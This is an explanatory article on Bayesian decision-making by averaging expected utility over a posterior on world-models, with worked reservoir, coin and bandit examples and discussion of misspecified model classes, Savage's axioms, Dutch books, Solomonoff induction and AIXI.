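# Choosing actions by expected utility over a posterior on world-models, and what happens when the model class is uncertain

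## How does an agent choose by averaging over models of the world?

The averaging rule is a way to make decisions without knowing how the world works. The decision-maker, or agent, may be a person, a government department or a computer program. It lists several models of how the world might work, weights each by its probability given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest weighted average of expected utility. The rule belongs to Bayesian decision theory, the branch of statistics and economics that represents uncertainty by probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Its compact form goes back to Leonard Savage, who derived the probabilities from a person's preferences over bets (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022, *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*). Economists use the rule to model central banks that do not know how unemployment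 responds to inflation. Statisticians use a version called Bayesian model averaging for forecasting, and computer scientists have built theories of learning machines around the rule.

The rule averages only over the models on the list. Battigalli and colleagues assume that the true model is on it. One of them, Massimo Marinacci, has since studied what happens when it may not be. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that every climate model is a simplification, so a policymaker cannot assume that any of them is right.

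### The parts of the rule

A world-model, or model for short, is a hypothesis that gives the probability of every observation and outcome for each action the agent might take. The term has a narrower sense in machine learning, where, as in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), it means a program that takes the current state of the world and an action and generates the next state. Such a program can serve as a world-model in the wider sense, and so can a guess about what an urn contains. Battigalli and colleagues describe a bet on an urn that holds n balls, each black or white. The bettor knows nothing else about the urn, so there are n + 1 models, one for each possible number of white balls. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent has to work out the rules of simple video games, and each model is a complete program that runs as a playable game.

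The model class is the set of models to which the agent gives some probability. The weights on the models before the evidence are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. The agent multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability which that model gave to the data (the likelihood), then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to one:

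$$P(M \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(\text{data} \mid M')\,P(M')}$$

The agent uses only its observations as data for updating its posterior over world-models. Ortega and Braun (2013) point out in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* that an agent can be surprised by what it observes and learn from it, but not by an action it chose itself.

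The last ingredient is utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, costs included. The expected utility of an action under one model is the utility of each possible outcome times the probability that the model gives it, summed over the outcomes. The averaging rule then takes the action a with the highest value of

$$\sum_{M} P(M \mid \text{data}) \times \text{expected utility of } a \text{ under } M$$

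So the rule averages twice, first over outcomes within each model and then over the models. Ghirri and colleagues call the uncertainty within a model "risk" and the uncertainty across models "model ambiguity". The rule treats them alike. A one-in-ten chance of disaster has the same effect on the choice whether it comes from a well-understood lottery or from a weight of one tenth on a model in which disaster is certain. One of the main disputes over the averaging rule and its rivals is whether an agent should ignore the source of a probability.

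### The reservoir

Suppose a reservoir operator has to decide whether to release water or hold it. Releasing costs 10 and rules out a flood. Holding costs nothing unless there is a flood, which costs 100. The operator has three models of the river, each giving a different probability of a flood if she holds the water.

| Model | Flood probability | Prior weight | Likelihood of heavy rain | Prior × likelihood | Posterior weight |
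|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Middling | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Wet | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

Before any evidence, the average flood probability is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08. Holding therefore has an expected utility of −8 and releasing has −10, so the operator holds.

Then heavy rain falls upstream. For simplicity, we assume the rain is evidence about which model is right but doesn't change any model's flood probability. The products in the fifth column add up to 0.26, the operator's prior probability of heavy rain. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the posterior weights. The average flood probability is now 0.158, holding is worth −15.8, and the operator releases. Her decision changed because weight moved from the dry model to the wet one, which now accounts for about 0.138 of the 0.158.

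### Why not trust the most probable model?

Acting on only the most probable model, as many people would, can lead to a different choice than averaging. If we ignore the rain, return to the prior weights and raise the cost of a flood to 150, the average value of holding is −12, so the operator should release at −10. Under the dry model, which is the most probable, holding is worth −1.5, so the operator would hold. Releasing is better on average once a flood costs more than 125, but under the dry model alone it is better only above 1,000. Between those figures, an operator who uses only the dry model holds and ignores a one-in-five chance that the river is dangerous.

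*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals, makes the same point about machine learning. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts that an action will do harm, the probability of harm that matters is the average over both. Ordinary training does not push a neural network towards that average, because a network that gives all the weight to one explanation scores just as well. Averaging has little advantage when one model has nearly all the weight and the stakes are moderate, because using only the most likely model then leads to the same choice and takes much less computation.

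Another shortcut is to draw one model at random according to the posterior weights and take the best action under it. This is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 proposal for assigning patients to two drugs. With a flood cost of 150, the operator would release water only when she drew the wet model, one night in five, whereas the averaging rule has her release it every night. Ortega and Braun defend the method for repeated decisions, partly because exact averaging takes so much computation, but for a single night at the reservoir it is plainly worse than averaging.

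### One choice and many choices

If the operator chooses only once, she could discard her three models and keep only the number 0.08. Averaging the models' predictions by their weights gives a single distribution, called the mixture. More generally, Hutter states in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the value of any policy under the mixture equals the weighted sum of its values under the separate models. Averaging the predictions and then calculating expected utility therefore gives the same answer as calculating expected utility under each model and then averaging. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) therefore write the rule in both forms in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, once over the posterior and once over the predicted outcomes.

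The problem changes when the agent can learn between actions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a mixture of two models as a weighted coin flip that decides which one runs from then on. The flip happens only once, so everything the agent sees afterwards is evidence about which model is running.

Suppose the reservoir operator has a colleague with only one model, in which floods have probability 0.08 regardless of rain. If a flood has utility −100, both hold. A rain report before the decision would be worthless to the colleague, but it could change what the operator does. With probability 0.26 it reports heavy rain, and she releases, with utility −10. With probability 0.74 it doesn't, so her average flood probability drops to about 0.053 and she holds, with expected utility of about −5.3. Her expected utility is −6.5 with the report and −8 without it, so the report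 is worth 1.5 to her. If she could learn which model was true, she would release only under the wet one, and her expected utility would be −4. Hutter proves that, in general, the best value attainable under the mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values attainable under each model.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. On a single toss, both coins have a 50% chance of heads. Over two tosses they differ, because the second coin never gives one head and one tail. An agent that wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, then stay with it after heads or switch to the fair coin after tails. Over ten tosses this gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

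A learning agent can work from a mixture of models, but the mixture must cover whole sequences of observations. A mixture over only the next observation lacks information the agent needs to learn. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove in *From Predictions to Decisions* that good single predictions are not enough for a range of decision problems. To test whether this matters in practice, Osband and colleagues then trained seven kinds of neural-network learner on artificial classification problems. The learners had similar average errors on single predictions (0.122 to 0.130), but their errors on ten predictions at once ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Learners with lower error on these joint predictions tended to do better in a repeated-choice task, while single-prediction error had no significant relation to performance. The problems were deliberately tiny, with two-dimensional inputs, so the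 gaps may differ in size for larger systems.

### Realizable and misspecified classes

A problem is realizable if the true process is one of the models in the class. Hutter assumes this throughout, and his idealised agent, AIXI, includes every computable environment so that the assumption holds as widely as possible. A class is misspecified if it does not contain the true process. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses the word in the same way. If the river's true flood probability is 0.15, the operator's class is misspecified, even though her average after the rain happens to be close to 0.15.

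Models that are all wrong can still be wrong by different amounts, and the usual measure is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). It is the average log-ratio between the true probabilities and the model's:

$$D(\text{truth} \,\|\, \text{model}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

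Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and a class of two models, one with 0.5 for heads and one with 0.9. Both miss by 0.2. For the first model the divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. For the second it is about 0.154. The fair-coin model is therefore the best-fitting model, the one with the smallest divergence. The other pays heavily for giving tails a probability of 0.1 when tails come up three times in ten. (A model that gave tails no probability at all would have an infinite divergence, and Bayes' rule would cut its weight to zero at the first tail.)

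KL divergence determines where Bayes' rule moves the weights. If two models start with equal weight, then after 100 tosses with 70 heads the fair-coin model is favoured by more than 1,200 to one, even though it is false. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the general result that when the truth is not in the class, averaging eventually puts all its weight on the single model closest to the truth in KL divergence.

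The divergence also limits how much reward an agent can lose by acting on a wrong model. Wen and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the square root of twice the divergence, which is about 0.41 for the fair-coin model. The actual loss can be nearly that large. An agent that believes the coin is fair has no reason to prefer heads, and if it bets on tails it wins with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, a loss of 0.4.

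### Three ways to be unsure of the class

**The weights are doubtful.** Even if the operator is right that one of her three models is true, she may have no good reason to give the wet one a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.3. With a flood cost of 100 and no rain, that difference changes her decision, because if she keeps the other two models in the ratio five to three, she releases at any weight above about 0.27 on the wet model. Evidence does not always correct a careless prior. Yao and colleagues consider a model with an unknown number, probably between −1 and 1, to which the statistician has given a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 leaves the prior just as flat over that range but divides the posterior probability of the whole model by roughly 10 or 100.

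**The true model may be missing.** *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) describes decision-makers who propose a set of models and fear that none is correct. It is then unclear what a prior weight means. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the main objection to averaging in such cases is that it seems contradictory to assign probabilities to models while knowing that the true one is not among them. Ghirri and colleagues suggest reading the weight as the agent's belief that a model is the best approximation to the truth. This gives the weights a meaning but weakens the justification for Bayes' rule, since knowing that a model is the best approximation does not determine how probable the data were.

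**Nobody can write out the list of models**, sometimes because it is too long and sometimes because nobody has thought of the right model. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) notes that even a bell curve with an unknown mean is uncountably many models, and for richer classes the average may be impossible for any computer to calculate. Statisticians use three labels for these situations, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) takes from a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith. A problem is M-closed, or realizable, if the truth is on the list. It is M-complete if the truth is off the list but somebody could describe it, and M-open if nobody can write it down because they lack the time, expertise, computing power or right concepts. The boundary between M-complete and M-open is not settled, according to *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024). If the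 reservoir operator has never considered that a landslide upstream could send a wave over the dam, her table has no row for it, so she has neither a weight nor a flood probability to put into the average.

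## What arguments support the averaging rule?

The reservoir operator could plan for her most probable model, or for the worst one, without making an arithmetic error. Defenders of the averaging rule argue that she should average because anyone who doesn't has inconsistent preferences, picks policies that another policy beats whichever model is true, abandons her own plans, or accepts bets that are certain to lose. Each argument rests on premises that an agent might reject, and all of them take the list of models as given.

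### Consistent preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as though it were maximising expected utility (Binmore, 2017, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*). Their proof covers gambles with known probabilities, such as casino bets. The axioms require the agent to rank every pair of gambles, with no cycles in the ranking. If it prefers one gamble to another, it must also prefer a coin flip between the first and any third gamble to a coin flip between the second and the third. Finally, no outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

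The utilities come from the agent's preferences. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Any other outcome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the first reservoir example, releasing costs 10 and a flood costs 100, so the operator is indifferent between releasing and running a 10% risk of a flood. Replacing every outcome with its equivalent gamble reduces any option to a single probability of getting the best outcome, and that probability is the option's expected utility.

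The probability that a river will flood is not known in advance. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), derives the probabilities from preferences too. He describes an act as a list of consequences, one for each possible state of the world. In his example, a man making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and each act has one consequence if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. For the operator, a state can specify both which model is true and whether a flood follows.

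Savage's best-known premise is the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage turns this into a postulate that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, a person's preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are.

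The French economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people violate the postulate. One version uses a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because 5 million seems worth a slightly smaller chance of winning. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Changing that shared prize to nothing turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. No utilities fit both of the common preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second requires it to be smaller.

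Binmore recounts that Savage gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, and revised them once he saw the conflict. Other people keep their answers and reject the postulate. Savage admitted that he could not refute a person who preferred their own taste to the theory. He could say only that finding a cycle in his own preferences felt much like finding a contradiction in his beliefs.

A person who satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates chooses as though maximising expected utility with one particular probability distribution over the states. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler derivation in 1963, in which acts can lead to lotteries with known probabilities. In their framework, an agent gives the wet model a weight of 0.2 if it is indifferent between winning a prize if the wet model is true and having a 0.2 chance of winning the same prize in a lottery.

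These theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky may bet as though red had a probability of 0.7. Binmore points out that if the player's bets satisfy Savage's axioms, his probabilities are as respectable as anyone else's.

### Policies that no other policy beats

The statistician Abraham Wald compared how well policies do under each model separately. His *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) proves that, under weak conditions, for any other policy, some policy that is best on average for some prior does at least as well under every model. Statisticians call this the complete class theorem.

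With two models, the theorem can be drawn on a graph. In an example with only the dry and wet models and a flood cost of 100, the operator sees a rain report before she decides and has four possible policies.

| Policy | Utility if dry model is true | Utility if wet model is true | Best when weight on wet model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | −1 | −30 | below 0.07 |
| Release only after heavy rain | −1.9 | −18 | 0.07 to 0.50 |
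| Always release | −10 | −10 | above 0.50 |
| Release unless there is heavy rain | −9.1 | −22 | never |

We can plot each policy as a point, with its utility under the dry model on the horizontal axis and its utility under the wet model on the vertical axis. The operator can also choose between policies at random, which gives her every point in between, so the available points fill a four-sided figure. The undominated policies lie along its upper-right edge, which runs from "always hold" through "release only after heavy rain" to "always release". Every other point has an available point above it and to the right. For example, if she ignores the report and flips a coin between holding and releasing, she gets −5.5 under the dry model and −20 under the wet model, both worse than if she releases only after heavy rain.

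Given weights for the two models, all the points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The best policy for those weights is the last point the line touches as it moves up and to the right out of the figure. Different weights give the line different slopes, and each point on the upper-right edge is a last point touched for some slope. So every undominated policy is also the best policy on average for some prior.

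*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that when the list of models is finite and every model has nonzero weight, no other policy does at least as well as the one that averaging picks under every model and better under at least one.

The theorem needs more conditions when the list of models is infinite. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses the same geometry to prove it for a compact set of models (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges), provided that each policy's performance varies continuously from model to model and that the set of achievable performances includes its boundary. Without compactness, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), the averaging policies are generally not enough, and the theorem must also include their limits. For example, the plain average of some measurements is an undominated estimate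 of the mean of a bell curve, judged by squared error, but no prior makes it the best estimate. The best estimates under wider and wider priors approach it without reaching it.

In long-run forecasting, every policy may be dominated. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) evaluates forecasters by their average error over an unlimited future. For any forecaster, some mixture of countably many models does at least as well on every process. But every forecaster is dominated unless some forecaster can bring the long-run error to zero on all the processes. If a forecaster has long-run error on some process, averaging its probabilities equally with the true probabilities of that process removes the error there without increasing it on any other process.

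The complete class theorem gives no reason to prefer one point on the edge to another. An operator who always releases to get the best worst case has the same policy as an averager who gives the wet model more than half the weight. The theorem also compares policies only under the listed models. Suppose floods on this river come from snow melting on clear, warm days. Heavy rain falls on half of the days and is never followed by a flood, while on the other days the chance of a flood is one half. Releasing only after heavy rain then has an expected utility of −30, while releasing unless there is heavy rain, the policy that looked hopeless in the table, has −5.

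### Keeping to the plan

An agent that will learn something before it acts can plan an action for each possible observation. Savage treats choosing such a plan as a single decision. With all three models and the original prior, the operator's best plan is still to release only after heavy rain, and once that rain has fallen, releasing is also the best choice under her posterior.

This agreement between the plan and the later choice is called dynamic consistency, and it is no accident. The expected utility of a plan is

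$$\sum_{o} P(o) \times \text{posterior expected utility of the planned action after } o$$

where o runs over the possible observations. Each term contains only one planned action, so the agent maximises the whole sum by choosing the best action for each observation separately, and that is what the averaging rule does after the observation arrives. Savage reaches the same result from the sure-thing principle, without using numbers. What the operator plans to do if there is no rain cannot affect which action she prefers if there is.

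Agents that use several priors at once can lose this property. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) considers an official who must approve or reject a policy after seeing a study. She holds a set of priors, all of which put the policy's average effect at zero, and judges each option by the worst prior in the set. Before the study, a commitment to approve whatever the result has a worst-case expected loss of zero. Suppose the study points the right way three times in four. If she instead applies the worst prior after each result, the expected losses from approving average 0.5, because different priors are worst after different results. She can therefore reject the policy after the study even though she was willing to commit to it beforehand.

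Dynamic consistency is only as valuable as the original plan. If the prior was poor, the agent will stick to a poor plan. The argument also assumes that the agent considered every possible observation in advance, including those that would change its view of the problem.

### Bets that are certain to lose

Suppose the operator will buy or sell tickets that each pay 100 if a particular model is true. She prices the dry ticket at 50, the middling one at 30 and the wet one at 30. If she is right that one of the three models is true, a bookmaker can sell her all three tickets for 110 and pay back only 100. If her prices added up to 90, he would buy the tickets from her instead. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. She can avoid this one only if her prices add up to 100, just as the probabilities of the three models must add up to 1.

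A similar trick works against an agent that does not update by Bayes' rule. The operator's prior implies a probability of about 0.46 for the wet model after heavy rain. Suppose the bookmaker knows that she will price the wet ticket at 60 if heavy rain comes. Before the report, he buys a wet ticket from her for 46, and they agree to cancel the deal if there is no heavy rain. If the rain comes, he sells her an identical ticket for 60, so the two tickets cancel out and he keeps 14. If it doesn't, he gains nothing from the tickets, but he can add a small bet against heavy rain at her odds, which gives him a profit either way.

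The same kind of argument applies to cyclic preferences. A person who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples would pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the original fruit and less money.

These arguments assume that the agent will always take one side of any bet. Binmore calls this a very strong assumption and doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it. The operator could refuse to trade, or buy wet tickets only below 15 and sell them only above 30, and the bookmaker would then have far fewer ways to exploit her. Even an agent that no bookmaker can exploit may be badly wrong. If the operator gives the dry model a weight of 0.99 and prices every ticket to match, nobody can make a Dutch book against her, but she will hold the water on a dangerous river.

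### Small worlds

Savage thought nobody could apply his theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to choose one detailed policy for the rest of his life, covering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because it is far beyond human ability, and added that even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way. He advised isolating a problem small enough to plan this way, which he called a small world. He could not give rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

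He also found that a small world can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks a picnic is equally likely to be at a lake or in a park. A new swimsuit is worth 9 to her at the lake and 1 in the park. A bet that pays her a swimsuit if the picnic is at the lake is therefore worth 4.5, and the opposite bet is worth 0.5. Anyone who treats the swimsuit as a prize of fixed value will conclude from her bets that she gives the lake a probability of 0.9. If this small world also includes enough coin tosses to divide its states finely, her choices in it satisfy all seven postulates, and the theorem yields 0.9 instead of the 0.5 that her own fuller view would yield. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled this way, but he could find no practical test for it and took that as a reason for caution.

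Many later economists and statisticians dropped the restriction. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), Binmore objected that the theory is valid only where it is always feasible to look before leaping. His later paper explains why by describing where the prior comes from. A person begins with gut feelings, imagines every body of evidence she might have, asks what she would believe given each, and adjusts the answers until they fit together. A single prior then summarises her answers, and Bayes' rule is a bookkeeping device that saves her from remembering them all. In a large world she cannot finish this work, because some of the evidence will involve possibilities she has not imagined. Binmore's example is Newton, whom nobody would blame for leaving out the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once. When such a possibility turns up, it may be more sensible to think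 again than to update.

Binmore argues against the claim that the averaging rule is the only rational way to decide in every situation. He accepts statisticians' use of a prior when similar priors have worked well on similar problems, and he counts any game as a small world almost by definition. Savage was stricter and thought chess too large to count as one. The rules of chess are short, but nobody can work through all the possible games, so a problem can be well defined and still too big for the theory.

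In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue that the theory doesn't match everyday data analysis. It describes an agent that is certain one of its models is exactly true, but statisticians, especially in the social sciences, are nearly always certain that none is. In a study of American elections, Gelman and Shalizi and their colleagues first fitted a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the model's predictions showed that this was wrong. A more complex model showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They used Bayes' rule to fit each model but not to find the fault in the first one, and they never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

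Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, reads the theory more modestly, regarding an expected-utility analysis as an argument that a real decision resembles a gambler's decision in a game of chance. The comparison may be convincing for some decisions but not others. For example, an insurer with decades of claims is in a position quite like the gambler's, but the operator of a new dam on an unstudied river is not.

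### Acting as if one had weights

Defenders of a wider use of the rule reply that the operator has to choose some policy. With the dry and wet models, if she releases only after heavy rain, she acts like an averager who gives the wet model a weight between 0.07 and 0.50. By the complete class theorem, any undominated policy on a finite list of models also matches averaging under some set of weights. So even if she refuses to state weights, she still acts as if she had them, unless she accepts a policy that another one dominates.

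As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the averaging rule concerns which acts an agent chooses and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. The agent therefore doesn't have to calculate anything. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of the next note would ruin the performance. Habit and practice may produce the choices that averaging would recommend, with much less effort.

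The reply is correct for a fixed list of models, but it does little to help the operator decide. She cannot make her choices using weights inferred from those same choices, and every weight between 0.07 and 0.50 fits her policy equally well. If the floods come from melting snow, her policy is the worst of the four, whichever of those weights her choices seem to imply.

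## What does the rule guarantee when the true model is in the class?

If the true model is in the class, an averaging agent's predictions become almost as good as if it had known that model from the start, and a short calculation bounds the total extra prediction error over all time. The guarantees for its actions are weaker. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can predict everything it sees and never find out that another action would have been better.

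### The total cost of not knowing

One way to score a forecaster is by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log-loss is the sum of the log-losses at each step.

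Let w be the true model's prior weight. The probability that the mixture gives to any data x is a weighted sum with one term for each model. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true model's term:

$$\text{mixture}(x) \;\ge\; w \times \text{truth}(x)$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\text{truth}(x)}{\text{mixture}(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

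The left side is the mixture's total log-loss minus that of a forecaster who knew the true model from the start. The bound holds for every sequence, however long. If w is one in a million, an agent predicting with the mixture loses at most 13.8 nats more than that forecaster over all time, and a weight ten times smaller raises the bound by 2.3 nats. If the true model is deterministic, the agent at this w of one in a million can give the correct outcome a probability below one half at most 19 times, because each such prediction adds more than 0.69 nats to its loss. If no model in the class is true, w is zero and there is no bound.

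Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, extends the limit to decisions that do not affect the data, such as whether to carry an umbrella. If each decision can lose between 0 and 1, the square root of the agent's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed forecaster's by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 5.3 for a weight of one in a million. With that weight, if the informed forecaster's expected loss over a long series of decisions is 10,000, the agent's is at most about 11,080. As the total loss grows, the excess shrinks towards zero as a share of it.

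The limit changes when the models form a continuum, as when a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1. A smooth prior then gives no single model positive weight, and the total excess loss grows without bound, but only as fast as (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of unknown quantities and n the number of observations. For a fair coin and a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1, Hutter's formula gives a limit of about 3.2 nats after a thousand tosses and 6.7 after a million.

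A smooth prior can prevent someone from ever learning a general law. Hutter considers someone who spreads her prior evenly over the fraction of ravens that are black. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, she gives a probability of about 0.999 to the next one being black, but only 0.001 to the next million all being black. She gives zero probability to the law that every raven is black, and no amount of evidence will change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies her prior probability for the law, which is zero. If she instead gives half of her prior to the law and spreads the other half evenly, the same 1,000 ravens raise the law's probability to about 0.999.

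### Agreement in the long run

A posterior is consistent if its weight concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. In a countable class (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), the true model's weight goes to one as long as it started above zero, the observations are independent draws, and no two models give the same probabilities. In more general problems, the weight concentrates on the set of models that make the same predictions as the true one. For example, if two models of a river differ only in what would happen if the dam were destroyed, their weights stay in their original ratio for as long as the dam stands.

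David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962. If two people see the same data, and the first gives positive probability to every event to which the second does, then the second should be certain that their forecasts will converge, even those about the whole remaining future. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions. A mixture that includes the true model meets the condition because it gives every event at least w times its true probability, where w is the mixture's prior weight on that model. So if two people give different but positive weights to the same countable list of models, and the list includes the true one, their forecasts will converge to the true probabilities and to each other.

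Consistency can fail in very large classes, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 with a problem that looks harmless. A statistician measures a fixed quantity many times, with errors that follow a symmetric curve of unknown shape. She puts one standard prior on the quantity and another on the shape. For some true shapes, her posterior gathers around wrong values of the quantity and stays there however many measurements she takes. Her class includes the truth in the sense that her prior gives weight to shapes that resemble it, but none of those shapes is close to it in KL divergence, which is the measure that matters here. If her prior gave positive weight to the set of models within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small, her average excess log-loss per measurement would go to zero.

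### Good predictions and missed opportunities

A forecaster of the weather sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicts. A doctor sees how a patient does on the drug she prescribed and never learns how that patient would have done on the other one. When actions determine the data, an agent has to plan with its own learning in mind. This is the Bayes-adaptive problem. The agent treats its posterior as part of its situation, alongside the state of the world, and chooses the action that attains the maximum in

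$$V(s,b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, V(s',b') \,\big]$$

Here s is the current state, b the current posterior, r the next reward, and s′ and b′ the state and posterior after the agent sees what happens. The discount factor γ is less than one, so later rewards count for less. The value of information enters through b′, since an action that yields little reward now may lead to a posterior that lets the agent choose better later.

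A gambler choosing between two slot machines faces a problem that statisticians call a two-armed bandit. She knows that the left machine pays 0.5 on every pull. The right machine pays 1 or nothing. It is either good, paying with probability 0.7, or bad, paying with probability 0.3, and she gives each possibility a weight of one half. Her discount factor is 0.9. Solving the equation gives her best plan.

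| Failures minus successes on the right machine | Weight on "good" | Expected payment from the next pull | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | right |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | left, for ever |

In the second row she accepts a lower expected payment because she may learn from the pull that the right machine is good after all. In the third row the information is no longer worth the expected payment she would give up, so she moves to the left machine. She learns nothing about the right machine from pulling the left one, so her posterior stops changing and she never goes back.

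If the right machine is good, she still gives it up with probability (3/7)², or about 18%. From then on she earns 0.5 a pull instead of 0.7. Her predictions are perfect, since she expects 0.5 each time and gets it. More patience reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, she waits until failures outnumber successes by four, and the chance of abandoning a good machine drops to about 3%.

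Given her beliefs, she has made no mistake, because further tests would have lost her more than she expected to gain from them. The averaging rule guarantees the highest expected value under the prior. An agent that must eventually find the best action, however much value it loses along the way, needs a different rule.

### A prior over every computable world

An agent's list of models is more likely to include the true one if the list is longer. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every model that a computer program could calculate and giving more weight to models with shorter programs. If the shortest program for a model has K bits, the model's weight is 2^−K, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. These weights are called the universal prior, and K is the model's Kolmogorov complexity.

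Putting this weight into the limit on log-loss gives K ln 2, which is 693 nats for a world with a 1,000-bit description. Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on this by more than a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the remaining assumption, that the data come from some computable source, as very weak.

The length of a program depends on which idealised general-purpose computer runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this as one of two well-known problems with Solomonoff prediction. The other is that the universal prior is not computable, so nobody can calculate its weights exactly. For prediction, the choice of computer matters less as evidence comes in, because different versions of the prior converge.

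AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, applies the averaging rule with this prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that AIXI, like Solomonoff's method, makes few errors in total when predicting the consequences of its own actions, but generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes. The paper also reports that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best attainable from the situation it has reached. Like the gambler, AIXI can fall short because it stops testing while its beliefs are still wrong.

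### Traps and dogmatic priors

Some mistakes are worse than the gambler's because they can't be undone. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and in each the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one, pressing a red button brings a reward of 1 at every later step and pressing a blue button brings 0. In the other, the colours are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in will do as badly as possible in one of them, whichever button it presses. The wrong button is a trap, an action whose bad consequences can't be undone, so the agent can't recover even if it learns which world it is in. No learning method can therefore guarantee low regret (the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned) in a class that contains both worlds.

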